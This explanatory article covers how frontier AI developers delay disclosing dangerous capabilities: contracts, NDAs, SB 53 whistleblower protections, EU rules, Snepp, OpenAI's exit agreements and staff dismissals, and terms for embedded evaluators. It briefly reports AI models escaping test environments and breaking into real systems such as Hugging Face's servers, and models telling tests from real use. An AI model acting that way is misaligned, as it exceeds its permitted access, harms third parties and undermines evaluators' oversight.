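# Contractual and regulatory delays on disclosing AI capabilities

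## What is being delayed, and from whom

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually learns what a new model can do long before anyone else. It may find that the model can break into computer systems on its own or help an amateur towards a biological weapon. The company then has to decide whom to tell and when, but a contract may require it to stay silent, a government may ask it to wait, and in principle a law or a court may order it to wait. Most of the practice of delaying disclosure dates from 2026, when models became good enough at hacking to make disclosure a pressing question.

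Findings of this kind are called dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities of a model that could materially help cause serious harm. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an American early-warning system, takes its definition from a 2023 executive order, whose examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal thought such definitions too vague. A company that cannot tell whether a test result counts may report everything or nothing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets a numerical threshold for what it calls catastrophic risk: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain listed kinds.

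Developers mostly find these abilities through their own testing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an example at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An earlier Claude model had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with a new model, Mythos Preview, the new model succeeded 181 times. It gained this skill alongside general improvements in coding and reasoning, without being trained for it. Outside evaluators can also discover or confirm such abilities. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and published the results.

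Capabilities are sometimes discovered by accident. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skill, several OpenAI models got out of the test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) concluded that abilities that had looked theoretical do carry over to real systems.

It is not always clear what is being delayed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recounts that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such a company has only its uncertainty to disclose. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a company may miss a dangerous ability altogether. It is then unaware of the ability rather than delaying disclosure, though the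 two look much the same to outsiders.

### Disclosure, release and report

Three separate acts can follow a discovery. Disclosure means telling someone outside the company what a model can do or has done. Release means giving outsiders access to the model. Reporting means notifying a public authority, and the report may stay confidential.

A developer may disclose a capability, release the model and report an incident at very different times, or do only some of these. Suppose a developer finds in March that its new model can break into hospital networks. It could publish the finding that week but withhold the model for a year while hospitals repair their systems. It may then have no incident to report, because nobody has broken into anything. Alternatively, it could start selling the model in April, behind filters it trusts, and say nothing about hospitals until an outside researcher discovers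 the capability in October. In a third version, the model escapes the test environment in March and enters a real hospital's records. The developer notifies the authorities in confidence within days, the public learns of it half a year later, and the developer never sells the model.

Anthropic disclosed the capabilities of Mythos Preview early but withheld general release. In its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company publicly described the model's hacking ability and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven partner organisations and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks before this public disclosure. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, a document that sets out a model's abilities and test results. According to *Claude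 Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published a model card without also making the model available commercially.

Disclosure tied to release can miss models used only inside a company, as the accident at OpenAI shows. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies an internal-only research model as the main driver of the incident. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. A model that stays inside the company therefore never triggers this requirement. Large developers must send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but those summaries are confidential.

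Distinguishing disclosure from release also helps in judging what a delay achieves. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* argues that defenders have time to prepare only if attackers either do not know that the capability is available or cannot get a model that has it. A developer that announces a capability but withholds the model relies entirely on attackers being unable to get such a model. This protection fails if someone steals the model or another developer builds one as good.

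### What a developer can hold back

One common reason for silence is that the information could cause harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is an example of such information.

The U.S. Code (2021) defines a trade secret as business, scientific or technical information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, divides this definition into three elements: the information is actually secret, its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has value because it is secret.

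A company may withhold information because it is an information hazard, which could endanger other people, or because it is a trade secret, which protects the company's own position. Both reasons can apply at once, and outsiders often have no way to tell which one led the company to withhold it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary on unreleased models, pointed out that a company whose internal model speeds up its own research has a strong motive to keep that model from competitors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example, the share of computing power that a company devotes to its internal models. Outsiders would learn from this figure how fast the company is automating its own research, and rivals would learn about its strategy.

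A developer can withhold anything from the fact that a capability exists to the model itself. Disclosing even that fact alone can sometimes do harm. Showing that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed in copying it, a danger Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Hiding the fact is also risky, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable.

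How strong a capability is must be disclosed separately from the fact that it exists, and measuring it can reassure people as well as alarm them. Anthropic's announcement said Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* summarises the British tests, in which the model outperformed earlier models but could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. Someone who knew only that the capability existed could not have judged how worried to be.

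The delayed information may also include how to elicit the capability, meaning the instructions, added software or further training that bring it out. This comes closer to explaining how to reproduce the capability. It matters most where others already have a similar model, because the right additions can bring out an ability that its users did not know about. It may also be a trade secret, if the developer has worked out techniques that its competitors lack.

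Flaws that a model has found in other people's software are what Bostrom would call a data hazard, meaning specific facts that an attacker could use directly. Carlini and colleagues withheld nearly all of theirs because more than 99% were still unpatched. For some, they published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but once the document is public, anyone can use the hash to check that they had it when they published the hash. They promised to publish each document no later than 135 days after telling the maintainer about the flaw.

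The last thing a company can delay is the model itself. Withholding it delays only its release, and the company can still be quite open about everything else. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the capability existed and published a good deal about its strength, but withheld most of the flaws and kept the model from nearly everyone.

### Who hears, and in what order

Third parties affected by a capability, such as the maintainers of flawed software or an organisation whose systems a model has entered, have the most immediate use for information about it. After the Hugging Face affair, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three break-ins by Claude models. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. The company identified all three on 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public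 on 30 July. It was therefore unaware of the earliest break-in for about three months, then deliberately staged its disclosure over six days. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it the week before OpenAI publicly identified its models as the cause. A developer's plan for who hears first does little to constrain a victim that has signed no agreement.

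Governments can use early notice of a model's capabilities to secure public systems, warn allies or have similar models tested. Anthropic said in its April announcement that it was discussing Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials.

Companies most want to keep their trade secrets from rival developers, yet rivals' models may have the same abilities or faults as their own. OpenAI's statement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later, in which it found its three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This is fairly good evidence that one company's disclosure can lead to discoveries at others. Companies have been slower to share test results with each other privately, partly because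 they fear leaks and partly because they are unsure whether competition law allows it.

Outside evaluators often see more than the public does. Anthropic redacted some passages in its published risk report on Mythos Preview, but let its technical staff read them and planned to show them to some external reviewers. It wanted both groups to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Charnock and colleagues propose making this kind of tiered access a general practice, with broad summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators or for third parties who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Some facts could go to auditors first and to everyone else after a short delay.

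Investors also have an interest in knowing about a capability, since one that invites lawsuits or delays a launch affects what a company is worth. That interest became more pressing on 2 June 2026, when Anthropic revealed that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, as SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* noted. A confidential filing is itself disclosed in stages, because the securities regulator reads the draft before investors do.

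The public may learn about an incident in stages. OpenAI gave a preliminary account on 21 July and explained a week later that the unreleased model was a research prototype. The full technical report came out in August, and Axios reported from it that the models had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. Whether the public "knew" in July depends on which of these facts is meant.

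### Where a delay comes from

A delay can come from the developer's own choice, a contract, a government's request or a legal order, listed roughly from least to most binding. The useful questions about each are who can enforce it, who can end it and when it expires.

| Source of the delay | Who can enforce it | Who can end it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own choice | Nobody outside the company | The developer, on any day | When the company decides |
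| A contract | The other party, through a court | The parties by agreement, or a court | On the date or event in its terms |
| A government request | Nobody, strictly speaking | The developer by refusing, or the officials by withdrawing it | On the date the officials named, if the developer goes along |
| A legal order | The state, with penalties | The authority that issued it, or a court | On the date in the order, or when a court sets it aside |

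Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's own test results as a primary motive. The April announcement gave no outsider the power to enforce the restriction, and in October 2026 Anthropic widened access to its most capable models on its own terms, through three tiers for qualified security professionals.

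Ranking requests above contracts is debatable, because a company can lose in court for breaking a contract but not for declining a request. But the government making the request may also be a customer, and it writes the rules, so refusing can hurt the company even without a court ruling.

The main American example is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). President Trump directed agencies to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to models with advanced hacking ability for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence. Its timetable applies to the release of models. Its nondisclosure terms apply to the government's own access, and nothing in the passage would prevent a developer from publicly announcing the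 capability on the first of the 30 days.

Legal orders to stay silent are the strongest source of delay, but they are also the rarest in the United States, because courts there seldom let the government forbid speech in advance.

Several of these delays can apply to the same fact at once. An evaluator's confidentiality clause might cover the hospital finding, officials might ask for it to be withheld for 30 days, and the developer might want to say nothing before a launch. After the 30 days ended, the evaluator would still have to keep quiet for as long as the contract was in force.

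## When a promise of silence can be enforced

A confidentiality clause, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA) when it stands alone, is a promise not to use or share certain information. It can keep the public from learning about a dangerous AI capability for years. But it binds some people much more tightly than others, and US and European law protect certain disclosures even when the contract forbids them.

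### What the promise covers

Much depends on how the clause defines confidential information. Hrdy and Seaman, two legal scholars who studied employment agreements disclosed in federal trade secret cases, found that the definition almost always goes beyond trade secrets to anything the employer told the employee in confidence. *Does Google's Non-Disclosure Agreement With Employees Overreach?* (2017), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticised Google's agreement with its staff, which covered "any information in any form" about Google or its business that was not generally known. Under such wording, a test result showing that a model can break into hospital networks is confidential even if no rival could profit from it. In *Bernier v. Merrill Air Engineers*, a commentary on an employment case, Pugh noted that courts often protect confidential business information that does not qualify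 as a trade secret.

Most confidentiality clauses exclude information that is already public, that the recipient already knew, or that the recipient worked out independently or lawfully got from someone else. These exclusions matter for AI capabilities because developers tend to reach similar abilities within months of each other. Once a second company announces that its model can do the same thing, it is hard to argue that the existence of the capability is confidential, though the first company's scores and methods may still be.

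Promises of silence in commercial agreements often last a few years, with trade secrets protected for as long as they stay secret. Those in employment agreements often have no end date.

Confidentiality agreements usually make an exception for disclosures that a law, court or regulator compels, often on condition that the other party gets notice first and can object. The exception lets a developer file an incident report that California law requires, but not send a warning that the law merely permits.

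If someone breaks the promise, the other party can sue for damages, but it has to prove what the disclosure cost. It can also ask a court for an injunction, an order forbidding the disclosure, but this helps only if it learns of the planned disclosure in time. An employer has a quicker remedy because it can dismiss the employee without going to court.

The clause's effect therefore depends on who signed it. A developer that signs one with a customer or partner mostly promises to protect the other party's information. For example, a bank that lets a developer test a model on its network will want the developer to keep quiet about the weaknesses the model finds there. The developer can still describe the model's ability in general terms unless the contract also makes the test results confidential. Both sides have lawyers and can bargain over exceptions.

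Employees seldom get to negotiate their confidentiality terms. They also owe their employer a duty of confidence under common law, even without a written agreement, and can lose their job and sometimes their shares if they breach it.

An outside tester signs a contract for a particular piece of work, and the contract's redaction terms determine what the tester may publish. The tester's weakness is that it depends on the developer for access, and the developer can choose not to hire it again.

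People who join a bug bounty, a paid search for model flaws, usually accept standard terms. If they publish early, the company can refuse to pay them and exclude them from later rounds. They may also lose the protection of any company promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules. Someone who finds the same flaw in the public product without joining has agreed only to the ordinary terms of use.

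### Where US law stops enforcing silence

An American court can refuse to enforce a contract term when the public interest against it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. Hoffman and Lampmann argue in *Hushing Contracts* that courts should use this public-policy doctrine to reject most agreements that hide serious harm to others, especially those that organisations draw up. Their article is about agreements that conceal sexual wrongdoing, and it recommends what courts should do, so it would be a stretch to treat it as a prediction about AI contracts.

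The doctrine is also a poor guide for someone deciding whether to speak. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016) explained that a court weighs the nature of the information, how the person obtained it and why they disclosed it. An employee who told only the government could therefore still face a lawsuit, and would probably need a lawyer to estimate the chances. Most potential whistleblowers did not know the exception existed.

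Statutes and regulations protect some disclosures more firmly. Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids "any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible violation of securities law, according to the text in force in June 2026 (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such contact breaks the rule, unless the agreement concerns certain information from a client's legal representation.

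*What, If Anything, Impedes The SEC's Whistleblower Rule?*, by the law firm Allen Matkins, points out that a company can break the rule without intending to impede anyone. The rule also applies to companies that aren't the whistleblower's employer. Mondaq's *SDNY Confidentiality Agreement Impeded Investors From Whistleblowing* covers a case against Collectors Coffee, an online auction platform for sports memorabilia that made investors sign agreements not to talk to the SEC. An outside tester could presumably rely on the rule too, since it protects any "individual".

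The second protection is an immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Congress based it on an early draft of Menell's (2017) article *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection*. An individual is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers contractors and so extends to an evaluator's staff. However, the wording leaves room to argue that a company could still sue for breach of contract.

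Federal contractors, which include some AI developers, face a further limit. According to a Department of Justice notice, agencies may not spend appropriated funds to enforce an NDA signed by a contractor's employee unless the NDA contains wording that preserves whistleblower rights. NDAs for intelligence work are exempt.

The SEC rule and the trade secret immunity are hard to apply to AI capabilities because both depend on a suspected breach of law, and it is usually legal for a model to be dangerous. An employee could go to the SEC if a developer preparing a stock market listing lied to investors about what its model could do. But if the developer said nothing and had no duty to speak, there might be no violation to report.

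### SB 53, and the people it leaves out

California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting some warnings about dangers that break no law. Section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, as published by FindLaw, bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from giving certain warnings, and from retaliating against an employee who gives them. The employee may warn the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

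An employee who sues must first show that the protected warning probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the warning. A judge can order temporary relief while the case is pending, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

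A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this definition could cover either a large share of a company's staff, including anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. California's older whistleblower law protects other employees, but only when they report violations of law. For example, it protects them if they report that their employer hid a critical safety incident from the state, but does not clearly protect them if they report a danger the employer could legally keep secret.

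An employee would have to judge whether a capability could cause enough death, injury or damage in a single incident to count as a catastrophic risk, and LawAI worries that uncertainty about this will deter people from speaking up. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a warning that criminals could direct the model to carry one out would not qualify, even if the attack could harm many people. LawAI also doubts that the fine for retaliation, up to $10,000, would deter a company with revenue above $500 million, though a lawsuit by the employee might.

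SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists their removal among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. This most obviously affects outside evaluators. The law bans contracts that silence covered employees, so it does not void a clause that stops an evaluator from telling the Attorney General about a danger. The developer can also end the evaluator's contract in response to a warning without breaching the retaliation rule.

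An evaluator can still report a critical safety incident to the state, since SB 53 lets members of the public do so, but the law does not protect evaluators who report. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one developer over a long period might persuade a court to count them as an employee, but an independent evaluation firm could hardly argue this. The firm would have to rely on the SEC rule, the trade secret immunity or the public-policy doctrine.

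### The European rule

The European Union gives outsiders more protection. Since August 2026, its 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive protects contractors and people who work for a company's suppliers, as well as current and former employees, and a contract cannot waive its protections.

It also protects a person who goes public after reporting to the authorities, if the authorities fail to take appropriate action in time. A person can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The disclosure must still concern a breach of law, so a dangerous capability alone would not be enough. A provider's failure to assess or reduce a serious risk might be enough, if the AI Act required the provider to do so.

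### How far a duty of prior review can bind

A contract can also require someone to submit their writing for approval before publishing it. The leading U.S. case on such promises is the Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1968 and signed an agreement not to publish anything about the agency without its approval, even after he left. He later published a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam without submitting the manuscript. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information.

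Snepp still lost, because the majority held that he had broken a duty of trust by skipping the review, whatever the book contained. It imposed a constructive trust on his profits, so he had to hand them over to the government, and left in place an order to submit future writings for review. At the time of the suit he had received about $60,000 in advances.

Snepp's duty was more to delay publication than to stay silent permanently. If he had submitted the manuscript and the CIA had objected, the agency would have had to seek an injunction to stop publication. The majority worried that a former agent might misjudge what was harmful, because the agency knew more about what could expose its sources.

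An AI company could similarly argue that its employees see only part of what it knows, and that a harmless-looking description of a capability might help an attacker. Even the dissenting justices accepted that employees owe a duty of confidence without a written contract, and that an employer can claim the profits when an employee misuses its confidential information.

But the majority relied heavily on the CIA director's statutory duty to protect intelligence sources and on a compelling government interest in secrecy, neither of which a private company has. In a footnote, it dismissed the comparison with private agreements not to compete, saying that private law meant to preserve competition had no bearing on a contract made under the director's duty. This makes it difficult for a company to rely on the decision.

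Justice Stevens, writing for three dissenters, would have applied the ordinary test for employment covenants even to the CIA. Under that test, a restriction must be reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest that the public interest does not outweigh, and it must last no longer than necessary. Courts in several states had refused to enforce covenants that had no time limit.

The case could help a company because Snepp's main defence was freedom of speech. The First Amendment restrains the government, so he could not have raised that defence in the same way against a private employer. Still, the decision seems weak authority for a lifelong duty of prepublication review at an AI company. The court decided it without full briefing or argument, and it has drawn lasting criticism, including Just Security's *Prepublication Review and the Quicksand Foundation of Snepp*. The remedy would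 also do little against a researcher who posts a warning for free, because there would be no profits to take.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, a dispute over former OpenAI employees showed that a company can secure silence without relying on a court. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who had seen the company's exit agreement. It forbade departing staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. A ban on criticism, called a non-disparagement clause, is broader than a confidentiality clause because it also covers opinions based on public facts.

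Employees who refused to sign the agreement, or who signed and then broke it, risked losing company shares they had already earned, potentially worth millions of dollars. Business Insider, citing Vox's reporting, quoted a California employment lawyer who called such a threat "egregious and unusual".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said he had not known about it, and called it a real embarrassment. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* then described leaked documents that gave the company the power to cancel equity. Altman and other executives had signed them, and one with Altman's signature dated from April 2023. His signature is evidence that he had the chance to know about the provision, though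 executives do sign incorporation papers without reading every clause.

OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms and would remove them from its standard exit papers. Senators asked OpenAI, in a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, whether it followed the non-retaliation rules that it imposed on its own suppliers. The threat of losing vested units may have kept former employees silent for years even though OpenAI never carried it out, so the fact that it never cancelled any is only a partial defence.

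### The dismissals of October 2026

The second dispute involved current employees. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had allowed to examine internal records of the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI's investigation began after a September news article about the design of its Astra model, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the company suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages on Signal, an encrypted chat app, to disappear.

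OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduced a statement in which the company said the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI told NPR each had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator.

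The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to that inbox for work and had not managed to get the access removed.

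The three researchers denied in their open letter that they were the source of the September article. They also said that board members and senior executives had known about their outside contacts. Engadget summarised the letter in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. METR declined to comment.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Disappearing messages could have hidden a leak, but many people use them routinely. OpenAI did not publicly identify the information it meant, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a model's design, which most companies would guard, or a safety finding that METR needed.

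SB 53 would do little to protect the three researchers' contacts with METR, because it doesn't cover disclosures to private evaluators. But if their warnings to superiors concerned a catastrophic risk and contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed the researchers anyway.

Clearer rules might have prevented some of this. The letter, which the blogger Zvi quoted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic took roughly this approach in its arrangement with METR that month, telling staff to share information except in certain categories, such as model architectures.

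### Three hard cases

Suppose an engineer who works on critical safety risks at a Californian developer learns that an unreleased model can shut down hospital systems, and that the company has decided to tell nobody. The engineer tells the Attorney General. SB 53 protects the disclosure and overrides the confidentiality clause if the engineer has reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger that the model will carry out such an attack without meaningful human oversight and kill more than 50 people. If the danger is instead that criminals would direct the model, the engineer would need to point to a violation of law. A colleague on an unrelated team would need to do so in either case. If the company has done nothing illegal, trade secret immunity is uncertain for both employees, so it would be sensible for them to describe the danger without explaining how the model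 works.

An engineer who tells a journalist is in a much weaker position. None of the American protections described above clearly covers a disclosure to the press, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect one even when danger is imminent. The company could dismiss the engineer and sue for damages. The engineer could raise the public-policy defence, which would probably be stronger if they had gone to a regulator first and told the journalist only what the public needed to know. In the EU, the same disclosure might be lawful if it exposed a breach of the AI Act and the danger was imminent.

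The third case is a developer that has promised a partner silence. The developer tests a model on a bank's systems under a contract that makes all test results confidential, and discovers that the model can break payment software that hundreds of other banks use. The whistleblower laws don't help the developer, because they protect individuals who report. The exception for disclosures required by law applies only if the discovery triggers a reporting duty, and a capability that has harmed nobody usually doesn't.

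The developer could ask the bank for permission, or breach the contract and warn the software's maker. Limiting the warning to the flaw and sending it privately to the people who can fix it would strengthen the public-policy defence and make the bank's losses harder to prove. A court might well side with the developer, but the developer's lawyers could not promise that. It would be safer to write an exception for such warnings into the contract before testing starts, when neither party knows whose software will turn out to be at risk.

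## Publication terms for outside evaluators

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models remotely, through the kind of access customers have. Some now conduct embedded assessments, working inside a developer with access to its systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's. This lets them find dangers that never appear in the public product. Nearly everything they see is confidential, so their agreement with the developer largely determines what the public will learn and when.

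According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. That month, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards existed for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, so each agreement has set its own.

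### What the agreement decides

An evaluator's access limits what it can publish. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as the developer's own staff who do similar work, and that the developer give a reason whenever it refuses a request. Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with METR comes fairly close. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies.

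OpenAI's November 2026 pilots are narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and a selection of internal tests. Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

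Apollo Research, another evaluator in the November pilots, can speak freely only with OpenAI employees whom the company has approved. If other employees approach its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish anything based on these discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, under a term that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This keeps hearsay out of the reports, but it also means that Apollo can't publish an engineer's remark about a failed monitor until OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds the failure in the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

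The developer usually reviews an evaluator's draft before publication, and may have the right to comment on it, remove passages or approve the whole report. CNA describes three tiers of outside evaluators at Anthropic. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those in the upper two need no approval but must accept certain redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, and METR is in the highest.

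Even a right to comment can change a report. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's models behaved in the Hugging Face incident. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their account in response to OpenAI's feedback. OpenAI's review also improved the report. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but agreed to two more visits after early drafts listed what the evaluators had been unable to check, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the third visit.

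If the review has no deadline, a slow developer can delay publication indefinitely. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the developer a limited time to identify factual errors and ask for redactions. OpenAI's September principles for assessors also included a period to fix findings before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* then provided for "responsible disclosure periods", under which the company can request a delay. According to Transluce's announcement, OpenAI has the right to see the report before release, but the announcement does not specify a number of days.

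The permitted grounds for redaction matter at least as much as the deadline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed allowing developers to redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. Under his proposal, a developer could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Apollo's terms also rule this out, but let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Commercial sensitivity is probably the loosest of Amodei's grounds, since most of what a company knows about its best model would interest a competitor.

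An evaluator with editorial control writes the report's conclusions. A developer with only a redaction right can remove a number from the report, but cannot make the evaluator write that the risk is low. METR's Frontier Risk Report studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four companies let METR publish it without their approval.

An exit clause lets the developer block publication of the findings altogether. Charnock and colleagues discuss a version in which the public would still learn that the review took place, what it was for and when it happened. They think such a clause might persuade reluctant developers to take part. Using it would draw some suspicion, though readers could only guess why the developer had blocked the findings.

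The last term, escalation, covers what an evaluator can do if the company ignores a finding or redacts too much. METR's March pilot at Anthropic seems to have had no formal escalation procedure. It may not have needed one, as Anthropic fixed one monitoring bug within 24 hours of METR identifying it. Transluce has a defined route through its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the complete findings, including anything redacted from the public version.

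Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators eventually be able to take the most serious unresolved cases to a government body, which would get a largely unredacted report written for it. They concede that developers may be less willing to host evaluators who can take such cases to the government, which is a real obstacle while assessments are voluntary. They also say agreements should preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights, which matters in California because SB 53 doesn't protect contractors.

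### From silence to a detailed report

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of publication. At the lowest, the public never learns that there was a review. The evaluator still reports privately to the developer, which can fix its systems without embarrassment or leaks. Developers are most likely to accept this arrangement, but outsiders cannot judge whether the review was any good or whether the developer acted on it.

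At the next level, the evaluator names the developer and gives the purpose and dates of the review, but no findings. This has almost no downside for the developer, but customers or politicians may mistake the existence of a review for a favorable result.

A summary report gives the evaluation's scope, the evaluator's access, the main findings, the limitations and the recommendations. It leaves out most of the evidence, so readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement. The evaluator and the developer may also disagree about what belongs in the summary. For example, the developer might want to leave out a near miss because nobody was hurt, even though it exposed an important weakness.

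A detailed report adds the methods, the evidence and the open questions. Outsiders can then check whether the conclusions follow, and other companies can look for the same weakness in their own systems. The drawbacks are fairly serious. The report takes longer to write and clear, it could expose vulnerabilities or trade secrets, and the prospect of it may discourage developers from taking part. Redactions may also remove the evidence that made the detail useful.

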